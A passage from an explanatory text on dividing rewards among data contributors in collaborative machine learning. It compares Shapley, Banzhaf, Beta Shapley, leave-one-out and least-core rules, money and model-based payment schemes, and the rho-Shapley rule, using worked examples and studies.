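In the earlier dispute between two hospitals, the Shapley values for a mixed validation set were averages of the values for each kind of patient because the Shapley value is linear. Without linearity, the rewards could depend on whether the mediator scored the two kinds of patient together or separately. Ghorbani and Zou apply this to single test cases: a party's value for the whole test set should be the sum of its values for each case.

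Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, reply that the mediator can define a single game on the whole test set, so there is nothing to add up. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, agree, although they dispute much else in the original paper. The argument from single cases does not apply to scores such as F1, which are not sums over test cases.

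The reply is reasonable for a single project with an agreed test set, but Young's theorem shows that giving up linearity has another drawback. Any rule that is efficient and symmetric but differs from the Shapley value must violate strong monotonicity in some cases. A mediator can do this by accident if it uses leave-one-out and scales the results to fit the budget. In the running example, scaling turns the raw amounts of 2, 1 and 3 into 3.3, 1.7 and 5. Now suppose that A and B overlap by 2 units instead of 4, so that they are worth 9 together and all three parties are worth 12. C still adds 3 to every coalition. Leave-one-out now gives 4, 3 and 3, and scaling these to a total of 12 gives C 3.6. C's reward has fallen by more than a quarter, although its contributions are the same and the budget has grown. Scaling any semivalue other than the Shapley value to a fixed total can cause similar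 anomalies.

The proof also works with a weaker form of linearity. According to *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989), the axioms need to hold only for the game in question, the smaller games that remain when some parties are absent, and sums and differences of these. So the parties don't have to accept any principle about how rewards from unrelated projects should combine.

Symmetry attracts less debate, but it leaves out things contributors may care about, such as the cost of collecting data or the privacy risk of sharing it. Game theorists have studied weighted versions of the Shapley value that drop symmetry. A simpler solution is to reimburse agreed costs first and divide only the remainder.

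### Other ways to weight coalitions

The main semivalues differ only in their weights. In the table, n is the number of parties and s is the size of the coalition that a party joins. Beta Shapley has two parameters, α and β, and the example uses α = 4 and β = 1.

| Rule | Weight on each coalition of size s | Total weight on sizes 0, 1 and 2 in the example | Rewards of A, B and C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
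| Shapley | s! (n − s − 1)! / n! | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 4, 3, 3 | 10 |
| Banzhaf | 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 4, 3, 3 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 if s = n − 1, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 6 |
| Beta Shapley | [β(β + 1)…(β + s − 1)] × [α(α + 1)…(α + n − s − 2)] / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)…(α + β + n − 2)] | 0.67, 0.27, 0.07 | 5.2, 4.2, 3 | 12.4 |

(In the Beta Shapley formula, a bracket in the numerator equals 1 if it has no factors, as the first does when s = 0.)

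In this example, semivalues differ only in how much of the 4 units of overlap they deduct from A and from B. The Shapley and Banzhaf values deduct half from each, leave-one-out deducts all 4 units from each, and this version of Beta Shapley deducts a fifth from each. C overlaps with nobody, so it gets 3 under every rule.

Leave-one-out gives up efficiency and ignores what a party adds to smaller coalitions, but it needs only one model for the full group and one for each possible departure, or eleven models for ten parties. It measures how much worse the current model would be without a given party. That makes it suitable for deciding whether to renew a contract, but not for dividing the reward for what parties with overlapping data have achieved together.

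The Banzhaf value also gives up efficiency. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, list the condition that replaces it, 2-efficiency, which requires that if two parties merge into one, the merged party receives exactly the sum of their previous rewards. This property also matters when a party copies its data. In the earlier example, three patients' records teach a model the same thing, and two of the patients are at one hospital and one is at another. With the Shapley value, the first hospital's share was two thirds if the patients were the players and a half if the hospitals were. With the Banzhaf value, each patient gets a quarter, so the first hospital gets a half either way, but the second hospital's reward rises from a quarter to a half when the hospitals are the players.

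Banzhaf rewards can add up to less than the value of the data. If ten parties hold identical data worth 1, each gets 1/512, because its data adds value only when no other party is present. Together they receive about 2 per cent of the value, whereas the Shapley value would give each party a tenth.

The main argument for Banzhaf in machine learning comes from *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022). Neural network training involves random choices, so the same data can give different scores on different runs. Wang and Jia valued 20 images, five of them mislabeled, in five runs that differed only in this randomness. The rankings were almost unrelated between runs, with an average rank correlation of 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out.

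Division rules can be compared by their safety margin, the smallest change in the coalitions' scores that could reverse the order of two players who differ clearly at every coalition size. The Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues. It gives every coalition equal weight, so an error in any one score has little effect. When the Shapley value is used to value one of ten parties, it gives the empty coalition as much weight as all 126 coalitions of four other parties put together, and an error in a heavily weighted score can change the ranking.

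The size of this advantage depends on the number of players. With three players, the Shapley and Banzhaf values produce the same differences between rewards, so their safety margins are equal. With ten, Banzhaf's margin is about 2.7 times as large, and it grows exponentially as more players join. A small group of hospitals would therefore gain little from switching to Banzhaf. They can also reduce the noise by training each coalition's model several times and averaging the scores, which is much harder with thousands of players.

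Kwon and Zou also use noise to argue for Beta Shapley. One more training example makes little difference to a model that already has hundreds, so its measured contribution to a large coalition may be mostly noise. In several classification tasks with 200 training examples, they gave a tenth of the examples wrong labels. Correctly and incorrectly labelled examples had clearly different marginal contributions to small coalitions, but the difference disappeared in coalitions of more than about 150. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, including sizes that don't help distinguish good data from bad.

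Beta Shapley gives up efficiency so that the mediator can put more weight on the informative coalition sizes. With α and β both equal to 1, it is the Shapley value. Raising α shifts weight towards small coalitions, and raising β shifts it towards large ones, approaching leave-one-out. Emphasising small coalitions helps to find wrong labels, and Beta Shapley did better at this than the Shapley value in Kwon and Zou's tests. The argument for small coalitions is weaker when valuing whole datasets, since a hospital's records may make a measurable difference even to the largest coalition. Weighting small coalitions also has a drawback for paying people, because it rewards duplicated information more generously, as the total of 12.4 in the example shows.

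### The core and the least core

Semivalues score each party separately, while the core, another solution from cooperative game theory, is based on what groups could get by leaving. A division is in the core if it pays out exactly v(N) and gives the members of every coalition, in total, at least what the coalition is worth by itself, so that no group could do better by leaving. There may be many such divisions or, as in the running example, none.

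Yan and Procaccia propose using the least core, which always exists. It consists of the divisions x that need the smallest subsidy e to keep every coalition satisfied:

minimise e, subject to Σ xᵢ = v(N) and, for every coalition S, Σ xᵢ over its members + e ≥ v(S).

In the running example, A must get at least 6 − e, and B and C together at least 8 − e. The rewards add up to 10, so e must be at least 2. When e is 2, the only division that meets all the conditions is 4, 3 and 3. This matches the Shapley value, but only by coincidence. If several divisions qualify, Yan and Procaccia choose the one with the smallest sum of squares. They note that this version satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-party axiom, but not linearity.

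In Shapley's glove market, one trader owns a left glove, two others own a right glove each, and a pair sells for a dollar. The Shapley value gives the owner of the left glove two thirds of the dollar, but the only division in the core gives that owner all of it. If either owner of a right glove received anything, the other two traders could leave, sell a pair for the full dollar and split the amount that owner would have received.

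Yan and Procaccia argue that rewards should prevent such departures if they are meant as market payments. They cite behavioural studies in which the core predicted how people divided payments in markets, while support for the Shapley value was weaker. In their experiments on valuing single examples, the least core did somewhat better than two ways of estimating the Shapley value when each method could score only a limited number of coalitions.

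When Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado repeated the experiments, the least core was better at finding the most valuable examples but no better at finding the least valuable. One of the Shapley estimates was about 50 per cent better than the least core at detecting wrong labels. They also question whether stability matters in machine learning, partly because most examples have values near zero, and such values are uninformative as a basis for payment. The objection is fair for single records, which cannot leave a project, but the argument for stability is much stronger when the players are institutions such as hospitals, which can leave.

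However, the least core breaks strong monotonicity, as Young's theorem implies for any efficient and symmetric alternative to the Shapley value. Young mentions an example by Megiddo that uses the nucleolus, a division that always lies in the least core. One party's reward falls even though the value of the grand coalition rises and every other coalition's value stays the same. If the least core sets the rewards, a hospital could in principle lose money by improving its data.

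### A short guide to choosing

If a few parties are dividing a fixed sum of money, the Shapley value is the best default. It is the only rule that treats equal contributors equally, pays out the whole sum and never reduces a party's reward because its contributions have grown. If the parties are worried that some of them might leave, the mediator should also calculate the least core and compare its subsidy with the most that any coalition's Shapley rewards fall short of its own value. In the running example both are 2, so no other division would reduce the worst shortfall. If the Shapley shortfall is much larger than the subsidy, the parties have to decide whether stability matters more to them than monotonicity.

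If the rewards are copies of a model, or the mediator only needs a ranking, the axioms do not require the Shapley value. It is still a reasonable choice because it splits overlap equally and is widely understood. Banzhaf is worth considering when there are many parties and training is noisy, and Beta Shapley is worth considering when the aim is to find faulty records. The parties' agreement should name the rule they choose, any settings such as α and β, and the measure of value.

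## Paying contributors in money

When a funder or buyer pays a fixed sum for a model trained on everyone's data, the mediator can divide the money in proportion to the Shapley values:

payment to i = budget × φᵢ / v(N).

In the running example, A receives 4, B receives 3 and C receives 3 from a budget of 10. With a budget of £500,000, each unit of value earns £50,000, so A receives £200,000 and B and C receive £150,000 each.

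This assumes that money rises in proportion to v, but buyers' prices may not. Suppose a buyer will pay 10 for any model that scores at least 8, and nothing for a worse one. C can produce such a model with either A or B, but A and B cannot produce one without C. The game is now Shapley's glove market, with C holding the only left glove. C gets 6.67, and A and B get 1.67 each, although the data and scores have not changed. If the mediator knows what each coalition's model would sell for, it should use those prices as the value function. Usually it knows only the price of the final model, so the parties have to agree to base payments on the scores.

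### Shares that a party might refuse

If the value function has diminishing returns, no party's Shapley value is higher than the value of its data alone. The proof takes two lines:

1. For any coalition S without i, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v({i}), because a party adds no more to S than to the empty coalition.
2. φᵢ is an average of these contributions, so φᵢ ≤ v({i}).

C reaches this limit, while A and B each fall 2 short. In an example by Sim and colleagues (2020), two parties have data worth 7 and 5 alone and 8 together. Their Shapley values are 5 and 3, so each party gets less than its data is worth alone.

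If A could sell its own model for 6 and B could sell its own for 5, they would refuse payments of 4 and 3. No division of 10 would satisfy all three parties, because A, B and C would want at least 6 + 5 + 3 = 14, so the core is empty. With diminishing returns, the core is always empty unless there is no overlap, because the stand-alone values add up to more than v(N). Keeping all three parties would require a budget of at least 14. If the mediator kept the payments proportional to the Shapley values, it would need 16.7, because B's payment would have to rise from 3 to 5.

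How serious this is depends on what the parties could actually earn alone. A hospital that contributes its records still has them, and can keep selling its own model unless the agreement forbids it or it loses its customers to the joint model. If A can keep selling its own model, the payment of 4 adds to its existing income, and A has no reason to refuse it.

The parties may also depend on the same buyer. A's model is worth 6 to a buyer with no other model, but a buyer who can get a model worth 8 from B and C would pay at most 2 more to include A's data. The three parties could not all collect their stand-alone values from that buyer. The problem is greatest when each party has its own customers and would have to give them up to join.

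Some parties cannot sell a model alone, perhaps because they have no sales staff or because buyers insist on a minimum quality. When the buyer accepted only models that scored at least 8, no single party could sell anything, so none would do better alone than with its Shapley payment. Pairs could still object, as in the glove market, because A and C could earn 10 together instead of 8.33.

### Negative shares

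Suppose a fourth party, D, joins the running example with badly labelled data that lowers the value of any coalition it joins by 1. The grand coalition is now worth 9. D's Shapley value is −1, and the others still have 4, 3 and 3, because D's presence does not change what each of them adds to a coalition. If D pays 1 into the pool, the mediator can pay the others in full.

D will probably refuse to pay for having supplied data. The mediator might then set D's negative share to zero, but the other shares add up to 10 and only 9 is available to distribute. Scaling them down gives A 3.6, B 2.7 and C 2.7, so these three pay for the damage D did. This violates strong monotonicity, because A's reward falls although its contributions are the same.

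Clipping also breaks linearity. If D's data adds 1 to the score on women and subtracts 1 from the score on men, D's total contribution is zero, but a mediator that clips the two contributions separately pays D 1. Clipping encourages parties to submit data that may be harmful, too. If a dataset is equally likely to have a Shapley value of 1 or −2, it does harm on average, but its owner can expect to earn 0.5 because the mediator counts a loss as zero.

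A pricing formula can have the same effect as explicit clipping. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for pricing text used to train language models. They rescale four measures of a dataset so that the worst dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1 on each, then combine them into a score, with the Shapley value making up 20 per cent by default. The score sets a premium on a basic price per token (a word or punctuation mark). Even a dataset that comes last on every measure earns the basic price, so a supplier of harmful text can double its income by supplying twice as much.

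Leaving harmful data out of the model is better. The mediator can define a coalition's value as the highest score it could reach with all or some of its members' data. This value function is monotone, so nobody gets a negative share. D gets zero, and the other three divide 10 as before. If the mediator has already trained a model for every coalition, this method requires no further training. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so the mediator should check the chosen combination on fresh validation data.

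A negative share can have causes other than poor data. *ForecastVal E*, a software project on valuing shared energy forecasts, describes a case where a forecast's value depends on its provider's location and the limits of the power network. In simulations, some providers could face penalties even when their forecasts were accurate. The project proposes an accuracy-adjusted Shapley value to address this. A mediator should therefore check whether a negative share comes from the data or from how the buyer uses it before excluding or penalizing a party.

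### Payments between the parties

Hospitals that build a model for their own use may have no outside buyer. The mediator can give every party a copy of the full model, but then A gets no more than B or C, although it contributes more. In *Trade-off between Payoff and Model Rewards in Shapley-Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2022) correct this by having the parties pay one another. They assume a fixed exchange rate between model quality and money, so in the running example a model of value 10 is worth 10 in cash to every party.

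Let pᵢ be the net amount that party i receives, which is negative if it pays. Nguyen and colleagues keep the Shapley value's symmetry and linearity and change the other two axioms. The payments must add up to zero because no money comes in from outside. A party whose data adds nothing must pay v(N), the full price of the model it receives. Only one rule meets all four conditions:

pᵢ = nφᵢ − v(N).

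This follows from adding v(N) to every party's payment. The new amounts add up to n × v(N), a party with useless data gets zero, and symmetry and linearity still hold. These properties are Shapley's four axioms for a game in which every coalition is worth n times as much, so the new amounts must be nφᵢ.

In the running example, A receives 3 × 4 − 10 = 2, while B and C each pay 1. Including the value of their copies of the model, A ends up with 12 and B and C with 9 each. The parties have divided the three copies' total value of 30 in the ratio of their Shapley values. The cash payments alone could not follow that ratio, because they would all have the same sign and could not add up to zero.

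An outside buyer counts as a party without data. If a buyer joins A, B and C, n becomes 4 and the Shapley values stay the same. The buyer pays 10, A receives 6, and B and C receive 2 each. This differs from the earlier division into 4, 3 and 3 because A, B and C now also keep the model for their own use, and B and C still owe A for that.

To handle parties with little cash, Nguyen and colleagues also work out who pays whom. Each party i must make payments that add up to v(N) − v({i}), the improvement it gets from the others' data. It must pay nothing to a party that never improves a coalition containing i, and equal amounts to parties that contribute equally to such coalitions. Together with linearity, these conditions again allow only one rule, in which party i pays party j the average amount that j adds across the orders of joining that start with i.

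For example, two orders start with C. A adds 6 if it joins second and 2 if it joins third, after B, so C pays A the average, 4.

| | To A | To B | To C | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | – | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B pays | 2 | – | 3 | 5 |
| C pays | 4 | 3 | – | 7 |
| Total received | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |

The differences between income and payments are 2, −1 and −1, as before. Nobody loses by joining, because each party pays exactly what the improvement in its model is worth, and whatever it earns from the others is a gain.

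### Trading model quality for cash

Sim and colleagues (2020) objected to charging parties for taking part because many that have valuable data may lack funds. The solution in Nguyen and colleagues is to let such a party buy only a fraction λᵢ (lambda) of the improvement. Its model is then worth

v({i}) + λᵢ × (v(N) − v({i})),

and its payments to the others shrink by the same fraction. The mediator can produce the weaker model by stopping training early.

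If one party pays less, the others earn less, so the mediator has to calculate all the fractions together. It looks for the largest ones, up to 1, for which no party's payments exceed its income by more than its budget bᵢ:

λᵢ × (v(N) − v({i})) − Σ λⱼ × φ(i|j) ≤ bᵢ.

Here φ(i|j) is the amount that j would pay i for the full improvement, as in the table above. The sum runs over all the other parties. Standard linear programming software can solve this.

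| Cash available | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C have at least 1 each | Model worth 10, receives 2 | Model worth 10, pays 1 | Model worth 10, pays 1 |
| Only B has 1 | Model worth 10, receives 1 | Model worth 9.42, pays 1 | Model worth 8.65, pays 0 |
| None | Model worth 10, receives 0 | Model worth 8.08, pays 0 | Model worth 7.85, pays 0 |

Even without cash, B and C get much better models than the 5 and 3 they could achieve alone, because they can contribute their data in exchange. B's model is slightly better than C's, although their Shapley values are equal, because B starts with a better model of its own. When B has 1 to spend, C also benefits, because B buys more of C's contribution and C spends the extra income on its own model.

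The middle row contradicts Nguyen and colleagues' claim that a party whose budget covers its full net price will receive the best model. B's full net price is 1, and B has 1 to spend, but C can now pay B only 2.42 instead of 3, so B cannot afford the best model. The published proof shows that the party's payment is at least a certain amount, but it needs to show that the payment is within the budget. The calculation still works, and a party that gets less than the best model always spends its whole budget.

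Nguyen and colleagues tested the scheme on images of handwritten digits, using five parties that held different digits. One had only zeros, and another had all the images of 6, 7, 8 and 9. They measured value by accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. With no cash, every party got a better model than it could train alone. They then gave the party with the zeros a budget of 0.3, which raised its payments to the others from 0.09 to 0.40. Three other parties spent their extra income on better models. The whole 0.3 ended up with the party with the images of 6 to 9, which already had the best model and so could keep the cash.

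The common exchange rate is the weak point. A large hospital may save millions with a model that a small clinic would rarely use, and the clinic might reasonably refuse to pay the same price. Nguyen and colleagues allow a party to limit the quality it wants, which helps a clinic that needs only a basic model, but not one that wants the best model and values it at half the price.

### Schemes in operation

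No scheme running in 2025 or 2026 appears to commit in its own documents to paying data contributors by Shapley value. The closest is Predico, a platform on which forecasters compete to predict the output of wind and solar farms, and which combines their submissions into a joint forecast. The Portuguese research institute INESC TEC developed it, and the Belgian grid operator Elia pays for forecasts. *Collaborative Forecasting Platform* (Carstens, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reports that the joint forecasts reduced the typical error by 6 to 8 per cent compared with Elia's existing forecasts.

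Predico originally planned to pay for both accuracy and contribution. Its *Participation Rulebook* assigns half of the prize money by accuracy ranking and half by each forecaster's contribution to the joint forecast, "calculated using methods like Shapley values or permutation feature importance". Even these rules did not require the Shapley value, because they allowed alternatives such as permutation feature importance, which scrambles one input and measures how much worse the forecast becomes.

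Predico's *Evaluation* page describes a revised scheme, introduced in June 2025, that pays by accuracy alone and drops the share for contribution. Its *Elia Program* page lists a monthly prize pool of €7,000 for each wind or solar resource, divided according to daily and monthly results. The documents conflict, however, because Predico's *Introduction* still calls the rulebook legally binding. According to *Our forecasting models*, Predico still uses Shapley values to assess which inputs are useful.

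Paying by accuracy alone, like stand-alone pay, ignores how much each contribution adds to the others. Two forecasters who submit nearly identical, excellent forecasts can take first and second place and together receive 67 per cent of that day's prize money, although the second forecast adds almost nothing to the joint forecast. A forecaster with larger errors that offset everyone else's might improve the joint forecast more and earn nothing. But competitors can easily check a ranking, and Predico says it wanted to reward consistent quality and reduce the effect of lucky days.

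Shapley payments for generative AI remain a proposal. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) suggests dividing royalties among copyright owners according to how much their works raise the probability that the model generates the content a user chose. *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes tracing the value of each generated song back to the recordings that influenced it, in the way YouTube shares revenue with the owners of music used in videos.

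Actual payments use simpler measures than the Shapley value. *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems* (Farchy and Blain, 2025), a report for an advisory council to the French culture ministry, describes how large image banks divide the money from AI companies by the number of images each contributor has supplied. It cites an estimate that Shutterstock paid an average of $0.0078 per image every six months. According to alderbrook's *Does Music Need a New Royalty for the AI Era?*, some early music licensing deals divide the money by streaming figures, which measure a song's popularity with listeners rather than its usefulness for training.

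Farchy and Blain consider the Shapley value practical only for specialised models that use a small number of known catalogues and earn a known revenue. For a general model trained on billions of works, calculating one catalogue's contribution could cost more than the catalogue would earn.

Even the example with three catalogues contains mistakes. It divides $100 into $42.50, $32.50 and $25, but its coalition values lead to $45, $30 and $25. Two marginal contributions were entered incorrectly, and the errors cancel out in the total. Checking that the payments add up to the budget would not have revealed the problem, so a mediator should also let the parties see the coalition values and repeat the calculation.

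## Paying contributors in models: the rho-Shapley rule

Unlike money, rewards in the form of models have no fixed total, because a mediator can easily copy a trained model. The only limit is on the value of each reward. In the running example, nobody can get a model worth more than 10, because the pooled data cannot produce a better one.

Sim and colleagues (2020) propose a scheme in which models are the only rewards and there are no payments. The value of the model that party i receives is rᵢ, measured by the same value function as the coalitions' data. The mediator has to choose these values so that every party has a reason to contribute its data and to stay.

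### What the rewards should satisfy

Sim and colleagues set out seven conditions. The table states them for the case in which all the parties work together.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| R1, non-negativity | No reward is worth less than zero. |
| R2, feasibility | No reward is worth more than v(N), the value of the model trained on everyone's data. |
| R3, weak efficiency | At least one party gets a model worth v(N). |
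| R4, individual rationality | Each party's model is worth at least as much as one trained on its own data: rᵢ ≥ v({i}). |
| R5, fairness | The rewards satisfy F1 to F4 below. |
| R6, stability | In every coalition, the member with the highest Shapley value gets a model worth at least as much as the one the coalition could train by itself. |
| R7, group welfare | The sum of the rewards is as large as possible. |

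The first five conditions are compulsory, R6 is optional, and R7 is a goal to approach as far as the others allow. R3 replaces the efficiency axiom, which required the rewards to add up to v(N). R3 has a drawback if parties may falsify their data, because a scheme in which some party always gets the maximum reward cannot make honesty strictly the best policy for everyone (Sim and colleagues, 2026).

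Fairness consists of four conditions:

- F1, uselessness: a party whose data never improves any coalition's model gets a model worth nothing.
- F2, symmetry: two parties that add the same amount to every coalition get equally good models.
- F3, strict desirability: if party i adds more than party j to at least one coalition, and never adds less, i gets a better model than j.
- F4, strict monotonicity: if party i's data becomes more useful to at least one coalition and less useful to none, and nothing else changes, i gets a better model than before. The only exception is a party that already has the best model the pooled data can produce.

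F1 and F2 are the null-party and symmetry axioms. F3 and F4 exclude stand-alone pay and leave-one-out, for the reason given earlier. The list omits linearity, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the resulting rule does not satisfy it.

The Shapley values meet F1 to F4, but if they were the model rewards, nobody would get the best model. The mediator can fix this by scaling all the values up until the highest equals v(N). In the running example, multiplying 4, 3 and 3 by 2.5 gives 10, 7.5 and 7.5.

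### When proportional rewards are too low

Scaling does not always satisfy individual rationality. In the two-party example of Sim and colleagues (2020) from the section on money, party 1's data is worth 7 alone, party 2's is worth 5 alone, and the combined data is worth 8, so the Shapley values are 5 and 3. If party 1 gets the model worth 8, party 2's proportional reward is a model worth 8 × 3/5 = 4.8, which is less than the 5 it can get by training on its own data.

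The same thing happens to any party whose ratio v({i})/φᵢ is greater than v(N)/φₘₐₓ, where φₘₐₓ is the highest Shapley value. Here the two ratios are 5/3 and 8/5. Diminishing returns make this more likely because they can reduce a party's Shapley value well below its stand-alone value.

Since copies are free, the mediator can improve party 2's model without taking anything from party 1. The rho-Shapley rule does this with an adjustable exponent, ρ (rho):

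rᵢ = (φᵢ / φₘₐₓ)^ρ × v(N), with 0 < ρ ≤ 1.

The party with the highest Shapley value always gets a model worth v(N). For a party with a lower Shapley value, the fraction φᵢ/φₘₐₓ is below 1, and a smaller exponent ρ brings the reward closer to v(N). If a party's Shapley value is a quarter of the highest, its model is worth a quarter of v(N) when ρ is 1 and half of v(N) when ρ is 1/2. Sim and colleagues exclude exponents above 1, which would lower group welfare without helping to meet any other condition. They also exclude negative exponents, which would give better models to parties with worse data.

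To find out how small ρ must be, start from individual rationality:

(φᵢ / φₘₐₓ)^ρ × v(N) ≥ v({i}).

Dividing by v(N) and taking logarithms gives ρ × log(φᵢ/φₘₐₓ) ≥ log(v({i})/v(N)). The logarithm on the left is negative for every party below the top, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

ρ ≤ log(v({i}) / v(N)) / log(φᵢ / φₘₐₓ).

The smallest of these limits is called ρᵣ. A party with the highest Shapley value imposes no limit because it gets v(N) for any ρ, and a party with useless data imposes none because its own model is worth nothing. In the two-party case, ρᵣ is log(5/8)/log(3/5), or about 0.92, which gives party 2 exactly 5. In the running example, B's limit is 2.4 and C's is 4.2, so individual rationality holds when ρ is 1.

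The formula needs non-negative Shapley values. If a party such as D, whose data is badly labelled, has a Shapley value of −1 and the top contributor has 4, the mediator would have to raise −1/4 to the power ρ, which has no real value when ρ is 1/2. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning*, suggest giving more weight to non-negative contributions, such as the contribution to the empty coalition. If the value function is monotone, no Shapley value is negative.

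### When a group would leave

If a group of contributors leaves to train its own model, every member can have a copy, whereas they would have to share money. The group therefore has a reason to leave if its model is better than the one each member would get by staying.

In the running example, B and C each get a model worth 7.5 when ρ is 1. Together they can train a model worth 8 and both use it, so they would leave. No group that includes A has a reason to leave, because A already gets a model worth 10.

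Checking every coalition would take too long with many parties, but the rule makes a shortcut possible. For each party i, the mediator looks only at the coalition Cᵢ, which contains i and everyone whose Shapley value is no higher than i's. Any other coalition in which i ranks highest lies inside Cᵢ, so if v is monotone it cannot train a better model. Replacing v({i}) with v(Cᵢ) in the earlier inequality gives the limit for stability:

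ρₛ = the smallest value of log(v(Cᵢ) / v(N)) / log(φᵢ / φₘₐₓ).

Since v(Cᵢ) is at least v({i}), ρₛ is never higher than ρᵣ, so stable rewards are also individually rational. For both B and C, the coalition Cᵢ is {B, C}, so ρₛ is log(0.8)/log(0.75), or about 0.78.

Sim and colleagues (2020) present R6 as a sufficient condition for stability, but under their rule it is also necessary. If party i gets less than v(Cᵢ), so does everyone else in Cᵢ, because their Shapley values are no higher than i's. The whole group would then do better by leaving.

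In the section on money, no division of 10 could satisfy A, B and C if each had to give up what it could earn alone. Free copying removes that obstacle, because giving everyone the best model is always stable. But sometimes no fair rule is stable. Suppose one hospital holds all the relevant records, worth 2, and two others each hold a different half of them, worth 1 separately and 2 together. F3 requires the first hospital to get a better model than the others. No model can be worth more than 2, so the others must get models worth less than 2, but they could get one worth 2 by leaving together. The formula therefore gives ρₛ = 0, and no other fair rule would do better. Little is lost if they leave, because the first hospital had nothing to gain from their data.

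### Why the rule is fair, and what the proof assumes

The Shapley value satisfies F1 to F3, and so does the rule, because it only raises the Shapley values to a positive power and multiplies the results by the same positive number. These steps keep zeros at zero, equal values equal, and higher values higher.

F4 takes more work, because an improvement in one party's data can also raise φₘₐₓ, the figure that the party's own Shapley value is divided by. The proof by Sim and colleagues (2020) has three steps:

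1. When party i's data improves, its Shapley value rises by at least as much as anyone else's. Take an order in which i joins before some other party, j. In that order, j's contribution can rise by no more than the value of the coalition that j completes. Now swap i and j. Party i completes the same coalition, and since the coalition without i is worth what it was before, i's contribution rises by the full amount. In orders where j joins before i, j's contribution does not change.
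2. Let party m have the highest Shapley value after the improvement. Before it, m's value was at least as high as i's, because i has gained at least as much as m and is still not ahead. If the smaller of two numbers gains at least as much as the larger, the ratio of the smaller to the larger cannot fall. So φᵢ/φₘ does not fall.
3. Before the improvement, φₘₐₓ was at least as high as m's value, so i's fraction of φₘₐₓ has not fallen either. Nor has v(N). Party i's reward can stay the same only if i was already at the top and v(N) has not changed, which is the exception that F4 allows.

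The proof uses the same ρ before and after the improvement. If the mediator recalculates ρ from the data, F4 can fail. Suppose the mediator always uses the highest stable exponent, which in the running example gives B and C a model worth 8 each. C then improves its records, which raises the value of the three parties' combined data from 10 to 10.3, while the value of every smaller coalition stays the same. The Shapley values rise to 4.1, 3.1 and 3.1, and ρₛ rises from 0.78 to 0.90. A now gets 10.3, but B and C still get 8, because that is what they could get by leaving. C therefore gains nothing from its improvement, whereas its reward would have risen to 8.29 if ρ had stayed at 0.78.

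A party's reward can fall when it improves its data. Suppose the data of A, B and C is worth 9, 6 and 2 alone, A and B's together is worth 9, A and C's is worth 11, B and C's is worth 8, and all three parties' is worth 11. The highest individually rational exponent is 0.87, which gives C a reward of 4.21. If better records from C raise only the value of the grand coalition, to 11.5, that exponent rises to 0.98 and C's reward falls to 4.14.

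Some schemes calculate ρ from the data. *Incentivizing Collaboration in Machine Learning via Synthetic Data Rewards* (Tay, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme that rewards parties with artificial records drawn from a model of the pooled data. It chooses ρ and the highest reward, v*, together, making both as high as possible while keeping each party's reward between the value of its own data and the most it could reach with all the artificial records. The logarithm of a party's reward is log v* + ρ × log(φᵢ/φₘₐₓ), which is linear in log v* and ρ, so standard linear programming software can find the best combination. The proof for a fixed ρ does not cover such a scheme, so F4 needs a separate argument.

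Tay and colleagues also put a floor under each reward. A party keeps its original records when it receives artificial ones, so its reward is worth at least v({i}) even if the formula gives less. This guarantees individual rationality for every ρ, but it can violate F3. Two parties whose data is equally good alone may both end up at the floor with equal rewards, even if one adds more to everyone else's data. Lowering ρ until no party needs the floor avoids this.

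### Fairness against group welfare

The table shows what happens in the running example as ρ falls.

| ρ | A | B | C | Group welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 25 |
| About 0.78, the limit for stability | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 27.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 29.4 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

When ρ is 0, everyone gets the best model, even a party with useless data, so the rule is unfair. But any ρ above 0 satisfies F1 to F4, even one so small that the three models are almost equally good. The fairness conditions determine who gets a better model than whom, but not how much better, so ρ has to be chosen on other grounds.

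A's model is worth 10 at every exponent, but A's lead shrinks from 2.5 when ρ is 1 to 1.3 when ρ is a half. Sim and colleagues (2020) describe this as altruism. Party i's model is worth (φₘₐₓ/φᵢ)^(1 − ρ) times as much as it would be under proportional rewards, a factor that is largest for the parties that contribute least.

How much this matters depends on whether the parties compete. A hospital that wants better diagnoses for its own patients has little reason to mind if another hospital gets them too. If A is such a hospital, it may have a selfish reason to be generous, because it is left with a model worth 6 if B and C leave. But a retailer or a bank may lose customers as its competitors' models improve. The value function does not include that loss, so the thresholds can't show whether such a party would stay.

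The three groups of researchers propose different ways to set ρ. In Sim and colleagues (2024), the mediator chooses any value up to ρᵣ, using a higher ρ to attract holders of good data or a lower one to raise group welfare. Sim and colleagues (2020) expect the parties to agree on a value, perhaps a low one if they do not yet know whose data will be most useful. Tay and colleagues set ρ by optimisation, although someone still has to decide how much weight to give a high ρ.

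Agreeing on ρ beforehand seems best. Once the Shapley values are known, the top contributor has a strong incentive to ask for 1, and the others have a strong incentive to ask for something close to 0. A fixed number also preserves strict monotonicity. But nobody knows the limits ρᵣ and ρₛ until the mediator has valued the data. The parties can estimate both limits in a trial on sample data and choose a number well below them. In the running example, an exponent of 0.5 would give B and C 8.7 each, more than the 8 they could reach by leaving. The agreement should also cover the case where the full data gives a limit below the chosen number. The parties could then lower ρ, which would weaken F4 somewhat, or accept that some of them may leave.

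### The objection to withholding a better model

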